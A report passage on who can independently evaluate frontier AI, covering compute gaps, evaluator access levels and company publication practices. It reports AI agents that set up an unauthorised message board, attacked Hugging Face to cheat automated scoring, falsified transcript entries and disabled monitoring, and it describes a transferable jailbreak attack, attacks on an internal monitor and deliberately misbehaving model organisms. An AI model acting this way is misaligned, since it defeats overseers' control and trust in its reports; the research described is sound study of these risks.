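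The chips themselves have improved. The median computing capacity reported in these papers rose nearly fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, from about 91 to 1,248 trillion operations per second. But Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models doubles every six months, which would mean about a thousandfold growth over five years. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures the speed of a researcher's hardware and the second measures all the computation in a training run. Company researchers also write some of the conference papers, and about half of the 2025 papers didn't give full details of their chips. Still, better measurement would be unlikely to close such a large gap.

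The prediction about scrutiny is harder to judge. The number of safety papers at the main conferences has grown enormously since 2019, so academics are clearly not paying less attention to the dangers of AI. But much of that growth could be work on small or outdated models, and a count of papers doesn't show how many examined a model that millions of people were using. Universities may well be producing more safety research than ever while checking a smaller share of what companies release.

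A shortage of chips also harms some kinds of research less than others. The study of language papers found that more computing power didn't ensure greater scholarly impact. Citations are a poor measure of safety, but the finding fits Anthropic's automated experiments, in which each short training run needed only one chip. A group with four GPUs could do many such runs in a week. It couldn't train anything like a frontier model, but few safety questions require a model of that size.

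### From a university paper to a company's model

University research does more for public safety if companies use it. Companies have adopted direct preference optimisation, for example, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed at Stanford in 2023. The usual way to make a chatbot behave as people want is to ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then use reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. The Stanford group showed mathematically that the second model was unnecessary. Their method adjusts the chatbot directly, making it more likely than before to give the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to give the rejected one.

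They tested the method on models of up to about six billion parameters, small enough for a university, and published it. Meta then used it to train Llama 3, a family of far larger models released in 2024, and reported that it needed less computing power and performed better than a standard reinforcement learning method. Nobody at Stanford needed access to Meta's systems. But Meta had a strong commercial reason to adopt the method, because it was cheaper and makes a chatbot more helpful as well as less harmful. The case is therefore good evidence that companies will use academic work that saves them money, but weaker evidence that they would use work that goes against their commercial interests.

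An attack that Zou, Wang and colleagues published in 2023 had a more limited effect. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a program that searched for strings of apparently meaningless characters that made open-weight models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the team had never seen. The researchers told the companies before publishing, but blocking the published strings gave little protection because anyone could use the program to find more. Zico Kolter, a member of the team, later gained more direct influence when OpenAI appointed him to its board in 2024. He went on to chair its safety committee.

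The ape-language critique is not a good example of university work changing company practice. Summerfield is a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, but he and his co-authors all gave the UK AI Security Institute as their affiliation. Newer studies use the controls they asked for, but other researchers could have improved their methods without reading the paper. The example suggests instead that a government institute can gain some of academia's strengths by hiring academics.

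Companies often influence university research too. BERT came from Google, and if Hendrycks is right, Anthropic's leaders helped make mechanistic interpretability fashionable. A university group that studies whatever companies release and funders currently like may be formally independent but add little variety to the research.

### What open-weight models are enough for

Some safety questions are about open-weight models themselves, such as how well their safeguards withstand attempts to train them away. Anyone who downloads such a model can make these attempts, so a university team has the same access as an attacker and can study the real danger without a company's help.

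Open weights are also enough for many questions about cause and effect. Researchers can test whether a certain kind of training data makes a model more deceptive by training several copies of a small model that differ only in that data and comparing them. With a closed commercial model, outsiders see only the combined result of thousands of decisions. Researchers can also use open models to compare methods of reading a model's internal activity, or to check that a proposed test of deception really measures deception. Mathematical work on what a safety guarantee would require may not need a model at all.

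The usual worry is that results from small models won't apply to larger ones. A team can reduce that worry by repeating an experiment on models of several sizes from different developers. If an effect appears in all of them and grows with size, it probably matters for frontier models too. However, some behaviour may appear only in the most capable systems. Researchers also can't learn from experiments on a downloaded model what a company put into its training data or how well the company's monitoring works.

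## How much safety work needs access that only companies can give

If most useful safety questions need inside access, as those about a company's training data and monitoring do, then either companies should do most of the work or someone should make them let outsiders in. If only a few do, outsiders can already do most of the work. There are several levels of access, and each lets an evaluator answer different questions, though people often argue as if an evaluator either has access or doesn't.

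### From the public product to the company's records

Anyone with an account can test a released product. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Masakhane, an African research community, used OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial APIs to test their models on science and truthfulness questions in African languages. Public access is enough to find out how well a product serves its users, or whether it will help someone who asks for something harmful. But testers see only the version with its safeguards on, usually after the company has decided to release it.

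A research interface gives testers access that the public doesn't get, which may include unreleased models, raw chains of thought or versions with fewer safeguards. Testers can then study how dangerous a model would be if an attacker got past its protections. With only the public version, they may be unable to tell whether a model doesn't know how to make a weapon or knows but refuses. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute models with some protections removed. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the institute sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and that OpenAI's fixes included retraining a model.

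With the weights, a researcher can also train the model further and inspect its internal activity. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained the model to be harmful to see whether a malicious user could push it past the company's danger thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough chips could run a similar experiment. Outsiders can do that with a closed model only if the company allows it.

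Training data and checkpoints help explain why a model misbehaves. A finished model may deceive its users without any sign of whether training rewarded deception. Checkpoints can show when the behaviour appeared, and the training data may show what encouraged it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model, but access to training data is rarer. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search that data for similar earlier incidents, and suggests retraining models without parts of the data to see what changes. At frontier scale, retraining would require a company's computing power as well as its permission.

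Staff and internal records can show whether a company does what it says it does. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated research, it read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the assessment. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Inside access can also let outsiders test a company's systems by attacking them. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses. They couldn't have found these weaknesses by testing ChatGPT.

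### Whether black-box testing is enough

The best-known argument for deeper access is a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators who can only query a model can't rigorously check many of the properties that matter for safety, even if they are free to design any test they like.

An evaluator without access to a model's weights sees only its replies to the prompts she thought to try. Even if it behaves well ten thousand times, she doesn't know how it would respond to a prompt she missed, or whether it behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. With the weights, she could search systematically for prompts that produce harmful behaviour, or train the model briefly to see whether it has abilities it hadn't shown.

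Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of access to a model's weights depends on the claim an evaluator is checking. Access should help most when she wants to support a claim of safety, since black-box testing can be enough to disprove one.

Access to one model can also partly substitute for access to another. For example, the attack that the Carnegie Mellon team developed on open-weight models also worked on commercial chatbots. But not every white-box method will transfer so well, and a tool for reading one model's internal activity may need to be rebuilt for the next.

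A typical academic group, with four GPUs, could do little with the weights of a frontier model. An evaluator needs enough computing power and specialists to use the access it gets, and few organisations have both.

Companies also have good reason to be cautious, since every outsider who holds a copy of the weights is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Open Philanthropy expected rising security requirements to make outside access harder. Evaluators can work on the company's machines instead, which keeps the weights with the company but lets it control the evaluators' tools.

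### Testers without an invitation

Even a tester who uses only the public product could lose her account or face legal threats. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a bomb, she has to ask it, which may break the company's terms of use. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues called for a "safe harbour" for researchers who test models in good faith.

Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a workshop that October, where many speakers supported the idea, according to the blog Freedom to Tinker. The speakers wanted technical protections as well as legal ones. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that software security has established procedures for reporting a flaw, but AI researchers were improvising. If a flaw affects a model that hundreds of other companies have built into their products, it isn't obvious whom the researcher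 should tell.

Since then, conditions have improved mostly for evaluators whom the companies invite. By late 2026, a few had contracts that gave them deep access and stated what they could publish. Those contracts don't cover a doctoral student who finds a flaw on her own. Adan and colleagues still describe lost access and legal threats as risks for researchers who probe models. They mention that Anthropic offers free API credits for safety research, but credits don't stop a company from suing.

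Protecting good-faith testers should be much easier to agree on than access to weights, because it wouldn't require companies to reveal any secrets. Companies would still need a way to tell a tester from an attacker who claims to be one.

### Access without control

Access is only one of the things that an independent evaluator needs. Adan and colleagues set out four conditions in a framework they call PAAI:

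- **Power:** deciding what to test and how to score it, and controlling the computing, data, money and model access that the test relies on
- **Access:** being able to use those resources on clear terms and for long enough
- **Adequacy:** having enough time, computing power and technical access for a rigorous test that suits the place where people will use the model
- **Independence:** being able to choose targets, publish, repeat the work and continue it without needing anyone's approval

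The framework was applied to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by the international network of state institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tests on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the scoring.

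Money doesn't fully explain who ran the models. There is no record of Canada running one in any of the three exercises either, though it may have chosen its role. Not every independent project needed much money. Only two of the twelve African projects achieved what Adan and colleagues call high independence. One, a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, took about 20 hours of GPU time. The other, a South African study of how models judge the sentiment of text, used the team's institutional hardware and some rented computing.

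Projects that designed their own tests but relied on outside resources were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues point out that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also worked from public documents, which may leave out some of what participants did.

The study's most useful lesson is that an evaluator can make a contribution and still be unable to repeat the test when the model changes. All twelve projects depended on resources that would run out. Well-funded evaluators can also be unable to repeat a test, since a company can let METR examine one model and refuse access the next year.

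### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can learn from temporary access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what the agents did and why. They couldn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. Their remit also excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

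OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. The investigators also questioned nine researchers. But they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either.

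They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given test problems that were impossible to solve as intended. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so they could cheat it.

The findings depended on how much data the investigators had. They had planned to stay two days, and at first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts selected for signs of intrusion. On their third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a search for any agent that had used the main message board. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one among the transcripts. This convinced them that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Wijk and colleagues say the return visits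 led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

Even near-complete records had problems. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, mostly as small experiments. The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes, and the investigators couldn't rule out that some had misled them.

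OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how the research model had been trained. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. Their access let them describe in detail what the agents did, but it didn't let them determine what in training had made the agents willing to do it.

### What OpenAI's four assessors may see

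The agreements OpenAI signed in November go further into training, but each covers a limited question. The table combines the terms reported by ITPro, by Mother Jones in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details |
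| METR | Checkpoints, samples of model behaviour and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear |
| Transluce | Selected released and unreleased models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents and approved researchers | Results, except those about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons and findings, though OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |

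Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring their reasoning would reveal it. With only the released models, Apollo could have tested the claim about provoking subversion, but it would have had little evidence on the others.

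OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can use it to decide where to look, but can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

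METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, METR ideally wanted evaluators to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because they reveal an evaluator's blind spots. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise.

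Limited access can be enough to support a narrow claim. For example, Transluce doesn't need to read OpenAI's internal Slack messages to judge whether the company's alignment tests leave gaps. But a team that may examine only one training run can't trace a problem into other runs, and an outsider often doesn't know in advance which records will matter.

### How far Anthropic has kept its pledge

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September. Since October, METR's team at Anthropic has had roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This arrangement is much less restrictive than OpenAI's, which uses a list of approved contacts.

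CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR. Architecture could matter for safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, for example, evaluators would learn less from reading its chains of thought. METR can publicly object to a redaction without disclosing what Anthropic removed.

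METR is the only evaluator with this access so far. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. In October, CNA said the partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage.

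METR published reviews of two other parts of the August report, on 20 October and 5 November. It had already reviewed Anthropic reports before it had an embedded team, so the two new reviews aren't clear evidence of what employee-level access adds. Anthropic has honoured its pledge with one evaluator, but seven weeks is too short to judge what METR can learn on site that it couldn't learn from documents and interviews.

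### Which tasks need inside access

Some tasks need inside access. People who can use only the public product can't investigate an accident that happened during training, test a company's internal monitoring or check whether it follows its own rules. Explaining why a commercial model learned a harmful behaviour usually requires its training data, and testing a model before release requires at least early access.

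But outsiders have done several of these tasks with a company's permission, and they can do some that its employees can't. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Competitors would be unlikely to open the same records to one another. The need for inside access is therefore a reason to negotiate or require it for outsiders, as well as a reason for companies to hire more safety staff.

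Much other work needs no special access, including tests of released products in neglected languages and the experiments that universities already run on open-weight models. Most safety papers at the main conferences have no author from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. But researchers tend to choose questions they can answer with the access they have, so this doesn't show that most of the work society needs can be done outside companies.

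People still disagree about how well findings from open models apply to closed ones, how much the weights improve a search for hidden dangers, and whether an embedded evaluator needs free access inside the company or only the records relevant to a particular claim. A company could help answer the last two questions by having three teams investigate the same question about the same model and publishing what each team found. One team would have only the public product, another would also have the weights, and the third would have employee-level access. Anthropic's three tiers could become such an experiment, but for now SecureBio and METR are examining different risks.

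## What companies choose to study and publish

Outsiders would need less access to a company's models if the company studied the most important dangers itself and published what it found. Critics expect companies instead to study whatever improves their products or reputation and neglect the rest, which would leave gaps that funders could predict. We can test that idea by comparing a forecast from September 2024 with the large amount of research that companies and universities have published since.

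### A forecast from 2024

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on one of the companies' websites or if its first author listed one of them as an affiliation. They put each paper in the best-fitting of 11 research areas.

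| Research area | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (training models on people's judgements of their answers) | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 24% |
| Robustness (behaving acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs) | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 4% |
| Honest AI | 4% |
| Safety by design | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 3% |
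| Model organisms of misalignment | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% |
| AI control | 0% |

A count of papers misses research that companies don't publish. Delaney and colleagues therefore considered three reasons a company might work in each area: to improve its reputation, to satisfy regulators or to make its models more useful. Work on human feedback helps with all three, because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult customers, less likely to produce illegal content and much more helpful.

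They expected companies to keep neglecting research on model organisms, which are models deliberately built to misbehave. News that a company had built a deceptive AI could alarm the public, and the results could encourage regulation. A company that had documented a danger might also be easier to sue for negligence.

They also expected companies to do little work on multi-agent safety, the study of what goes wrong when AI systems interact. If two companies' agents cause an accident, it may be hard to say who is to blame, so neither company has much reputation at stake. They expected the same for safety by design, which looks for kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe than deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models. That research could take many years, and no well-developed alternative to deep learning exists.

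Delaney and colleagues called these predictions tentative. Anthropic's researchers had pioneered model organisms and might continue that work regardless of incentives, and DeepMind was already working on multi-agent problems. Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to take up AI control if outside researchers showed it was promising.

### Problems with the count

Stein-Perlman (2024) linked to the study in *IAPS*, a forum post named after the think tank that published the study. Readers found problems with the data. Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said the study missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability research. He also thought the human feedback category was too broad, since it seemed to include almost any paper on later-stage training that mentioned aligning a model.

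Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had none of the search terms in their titles and weren't on DeepMind's website. The study counted a set of informal research updates from Anthropic because Anthropic's website labeled it a paper, but left out DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered just as good.

These omissions matter little for the popular areas. Adding the three interpretability papers at the top of Conmy's list would raise that area's share from 24% to about 27%. The zero for multi-agent safety is less reliable. DeepMind had published *Melting Pot 2.0*, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, but its title contained none of the search terms. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the zero understates DeepMind's work in this area.

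Another reader took the small number of company papers as evidence that most safety research happens elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that counting papers wasn't a good way to tell, though he thought outside research had probably produced more safety progress in total. A count is a poor guide to who does the best work, but it is better at showing that hardly anyone is working on a subject, as long as the search would have found their papers.

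### Companies did build misbehaving models

The forecast was most clearly wrong about model organisms. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) follows up on other researchers' surprising finding that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may start to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

OpenAI's team produced this effect by training models on incorrect answers in many subjects. They found a pattern of activity inside the models that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. A little further training on harmless examples could also reverse the effect.

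Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 misbehaving models for anyone to study. The team came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme, MATS and the University of Freiburg. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, the last of which fits poorly with the forecast.

The team made the main set of models by training the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B either on conversations that displayed the behaviour or on invented documents that described it. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% when another model supplied many varied pieces of text for the questioned model to continue.

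Tools that read or alter the models' internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools. This complicates the argument that evaluators need white-box access, although the agent may have used those tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had produced.

University researchers have also taken up the subject, and some are checking how well others have built these models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) lists 11 earlier papers, ten of them from 2025 or 2026. All 11 measured whether the models showed the intended behaviour, but none fully measured whether the models could still hold a normal conversation.

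A model damaged by its training is a poor stand-in for a commercial one. Wang and colleagues tested 80 models from one published collection and found that their conversation quality averaged about 86% of the original model's. Their written reasoning had also become much easier to distinguish from the original's. Retraining the models with direct preference optimisation, the Stanford method, significantly reduced the damage.

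In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn asked where AI models' bad personas come from. They searched a million web documents from an open training dataset and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harm.

Delaney and colleagues seem to have misjudged the incentives. Anthropic wanted vivid results to show policymakers, as with the blackmail test, so the chance of encouraging regulation didn't deter it. One forum reader had also pointed out that trying to build deceptive models could weaken the case for regulation, because AI would look safer if this proved difficult.

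Model organisms also proved useful, because a company needs a model whose hidden behaviour it already knows to test whether an auditing tool can find such behaviour. The caveat about Anthropic was sound, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI took part.

### Multi-agent safety and safety by design

The forecast was more accurate about multi-agent safety, though companies haven't ignored the subject. A large group from many institutions, including Google DeepMind, wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). A team made up entirely of DeepMind researchers wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AI with human-level general abilities might first appear as a group of cooperating agents, none of which has such abilities alone. They propose managing this with controlled markets where agents deal with one another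 under rules, with records and oversight.

Tomašev and colleagues also say this possibility has had far less attention than the arrival of a single powerful system, and this supports the forecast. The lack of attention matters because, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) explains, tests of single agents can't predict collusion between agents, or one agent's error spreading through a whole system. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described multi-agent governance as a pressing challenge. Universities haven't filled the gap, judging by the 2026 classification of conference papers, which put only 45 of its 2,328 safety papers under multi-agent safety.

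The Hugging Face attack removed one reason for the neglect, because the agents were all OpenAI's and California knew whom to sue. Companies now have a strong incentive to study how their own agents behave in groups, but less reason to study how those agents interact with a competitor's. Delaney and colleagues noted that studying those interactions might require rivals to work together, which could raise antitrust concerns.

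It is unclear whether companies still neglect safety by design. The argument that they have little incentive to study it looks strong, since a company that has built its business on deep learning gains little from replacing it. But a similar argument about model organisms turned out to be wrong. Safety by design does have public funding, with Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committing £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

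Companies have taken up AI control, as Delaney and colleagues expected. OpenAI, for example, uses a system to monitor its internal agents. Delaney and colleagues also saw little reason for companies to cut back sharply in areas that were already popular, but Transformer reported in 2025 that DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work. A funder could use the paper's three incentives to look for gaps, but should check what companies have published since the paper came out before paying to fill one.

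### Harms that appear after release

Delaney and colleagues counted only technical research on developing safe models. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) also looked for work on harms that appear once people use AI products. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety or reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

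Many of these papers had authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited the company with half of the paper and half of its citations.

Counted this way, the universities wrote 3,578 generative AI papers and the companies wrote 1,527. But company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. The companies' choice of topics therefore seems to influence what other researchers study.

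Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for subjects they considered high-stakes, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. They found these subjects in only 4% of all generative AI papers from companies and 6% of those from universities, including papers that weren't about safety. An appendix gives smaller paper totals for each group, which would make the shares about 5% and 7%.

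| Subject | University papers (share of all) | Company papers (share of all) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
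| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Some of these figures fit a commercial explanation. Companies gave twice as large a share of their attention as universities did to false statements and coding errors, which annoy customers, and a much smaller share to misinformation, which mostly harms other people. Strauss and colleagues also found that companies had largely stopped working on ethics and bias. Similar differences existed before ChatGPT. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that company researchers specialised in subjects such as advertising and computer hardware, while academics did relatively more on health, law and ethics.

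But universities and companies differed little in how much they studied most of the neglected subjects, so commercial incentives are probably not the whole explanation. The category covering persuasion, flattery and addiction made up about 0.4% of the papers in both groups, and none of those papers dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

Strauss and colleagues partly blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think spread from the companies to universities. They also point out that academics can't easily study the harms of AI products without records of how people use them, which the companies keep to themselves. If they are right, this secrecy helps to explain why universities neglect these subjects too.

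The search probably also missed relevant work, because it counted a paper as medical only if the title or abstract contained a term such as "hospital" or "clinician". A study of how chatbots diagnose patients might not use any of these terms. The figures are better for comparing companies with universities than for judging how much research exists.

### Review before publication

Companies publish some of their research late or not at all. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

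DeepMind has tightened its publication rules too. *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research to give Google an edge* (2025) draws on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini model look worse than rival models. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind delayed some papers by up to six months and blocked others. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a researcher who couldn't imagine DeepMind now publishing Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design that made ChatGPT possible.

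Strict rules may also drive researchers away. Researchers at Zeki, who analysed staff moves, think the new rules may have made DeepMind less attractive (Fortune, 2026). A quarter of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but people also change jobs for money or to work on a different model.

DeepMind says that under its process researchers learn early what they will be able to publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in DeepMind's generative AI papers between 2023 and 2024. They also found declines at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so company secrecy is unlikely to fully explain the fall.

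Companies have some good reasons to withhold safety research. As Delaney and colleagues note, a paper on defending a model can show attackers what they need to overcome, so companies may do more work on robustness than they publish. Safety methods can also make a model more capable, and publishing them could help competitors or foreign governments.

The staff accounts are mostly about AI research in general, so they don't show how often companies suppress safety findings. Review doesn't stop every embarrassing result, since Anthropic published the blackmail test and OpenAI reported that its own agents could disable monitoring.

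### Not studied or not published

A gap in published research can mean that a company hasn't studied a danger, or that it has but hasn't published the results. Delaney and Guest, in *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, want governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps. That makes sense if nobody has done the research, but if a company already has the results, getting it to publish them or show them to an evaluator would usually be cheaper than funding the work again.

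Neither count of papers is enough to distinguish these cases. The staff accounts show that companies hold back finished work, but not which subjects it covers. Inside access provides better evidence. For example, METR, an outside organization, saw the passages that Anthropic had cut from a public risk assessment.

Companies also leave gaps in what they report about their tests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, examined whether developers reported test results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model and was the most open of the companies, but FAR.AI found worrying gaps at other companies. When a company reports only one set of results, readers can't tell whether it skipped the other tests or withheld the results.

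Sometimes a company's products show that it must have done research it hasn't published. For example, companies filter harmful requests and could hardly build a good filter without testing it. But Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, so companies probably know much more about it than they publish.

Strict review can also stop research from starting. The former OpenAI employee said it affected which projects people were willing to take on, because they didn't want to spend a long time on work they might never be allowed to publish. A company could therefore have no findings to withhold on an embarrassing subject because its staff had learned not to study it.

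University researchers have less reason to keep results secret, so when they publish little on a subject, they have probably done little work on it. The table lists the subjects on which companies, universities or both seem to have published little.

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and bias | Little recent work published | Much more active |
| Misinformation, medical and financial uses | Little published | More, but still little |
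| Persuasion and flattery | Little published | Little |
| Addiction to chatbots and relationships with them | No papers found up to March 2025 | No papers found up to March 2025 |
| Filters and moderation in real products | Probably studied but rarely published | Little |
| Interactions between different companies' agents | Little, mostly from DeepMind | Little |
| Safety by design | Little up to July 2024, unclear since | No well-developed alternative to deep learning |
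| AI control | Now in use, with few papers | Little at the main conferences |

Addiction to chatbots and relationships with them are the most worrying of these topics, because companies have the conversations needed to study them while universities have the psychologists. Brundage and colleagues already want auditors to look for emotional dependence on chatbots. An auditor with access to staff could begin by asking whether the company has studied the problem and, if so, where the results are.

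## Whether outside evaluators can be independent of the companies they assess

An auditor who asks a company what it has studied but not published is useful only if she will report an unwelcome answer. She may hesitate if the company pays her, decides what she can read or might hire her next year. Even an auditor who doesn't hesitate adds little if she checks the same things as the company's own staff.

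Some invented numbers show how much that last problem matters. Suppose a model has 100 serious faults. The company's own tests miss 20 of them, and an outside evaluator would miss 30. If the evaluator's mistakes have nothing to do with the company's, she overlooks 30% of the 20 faults that the company missed, and 6 get past both checks:

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%

Now suppose she used to work at the company, runs similar tests and has similar ideas about what could go wrong. She still misses 30 faults, but they include 80% of those the company missed, so 16 get past both checks:

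0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, or 16%

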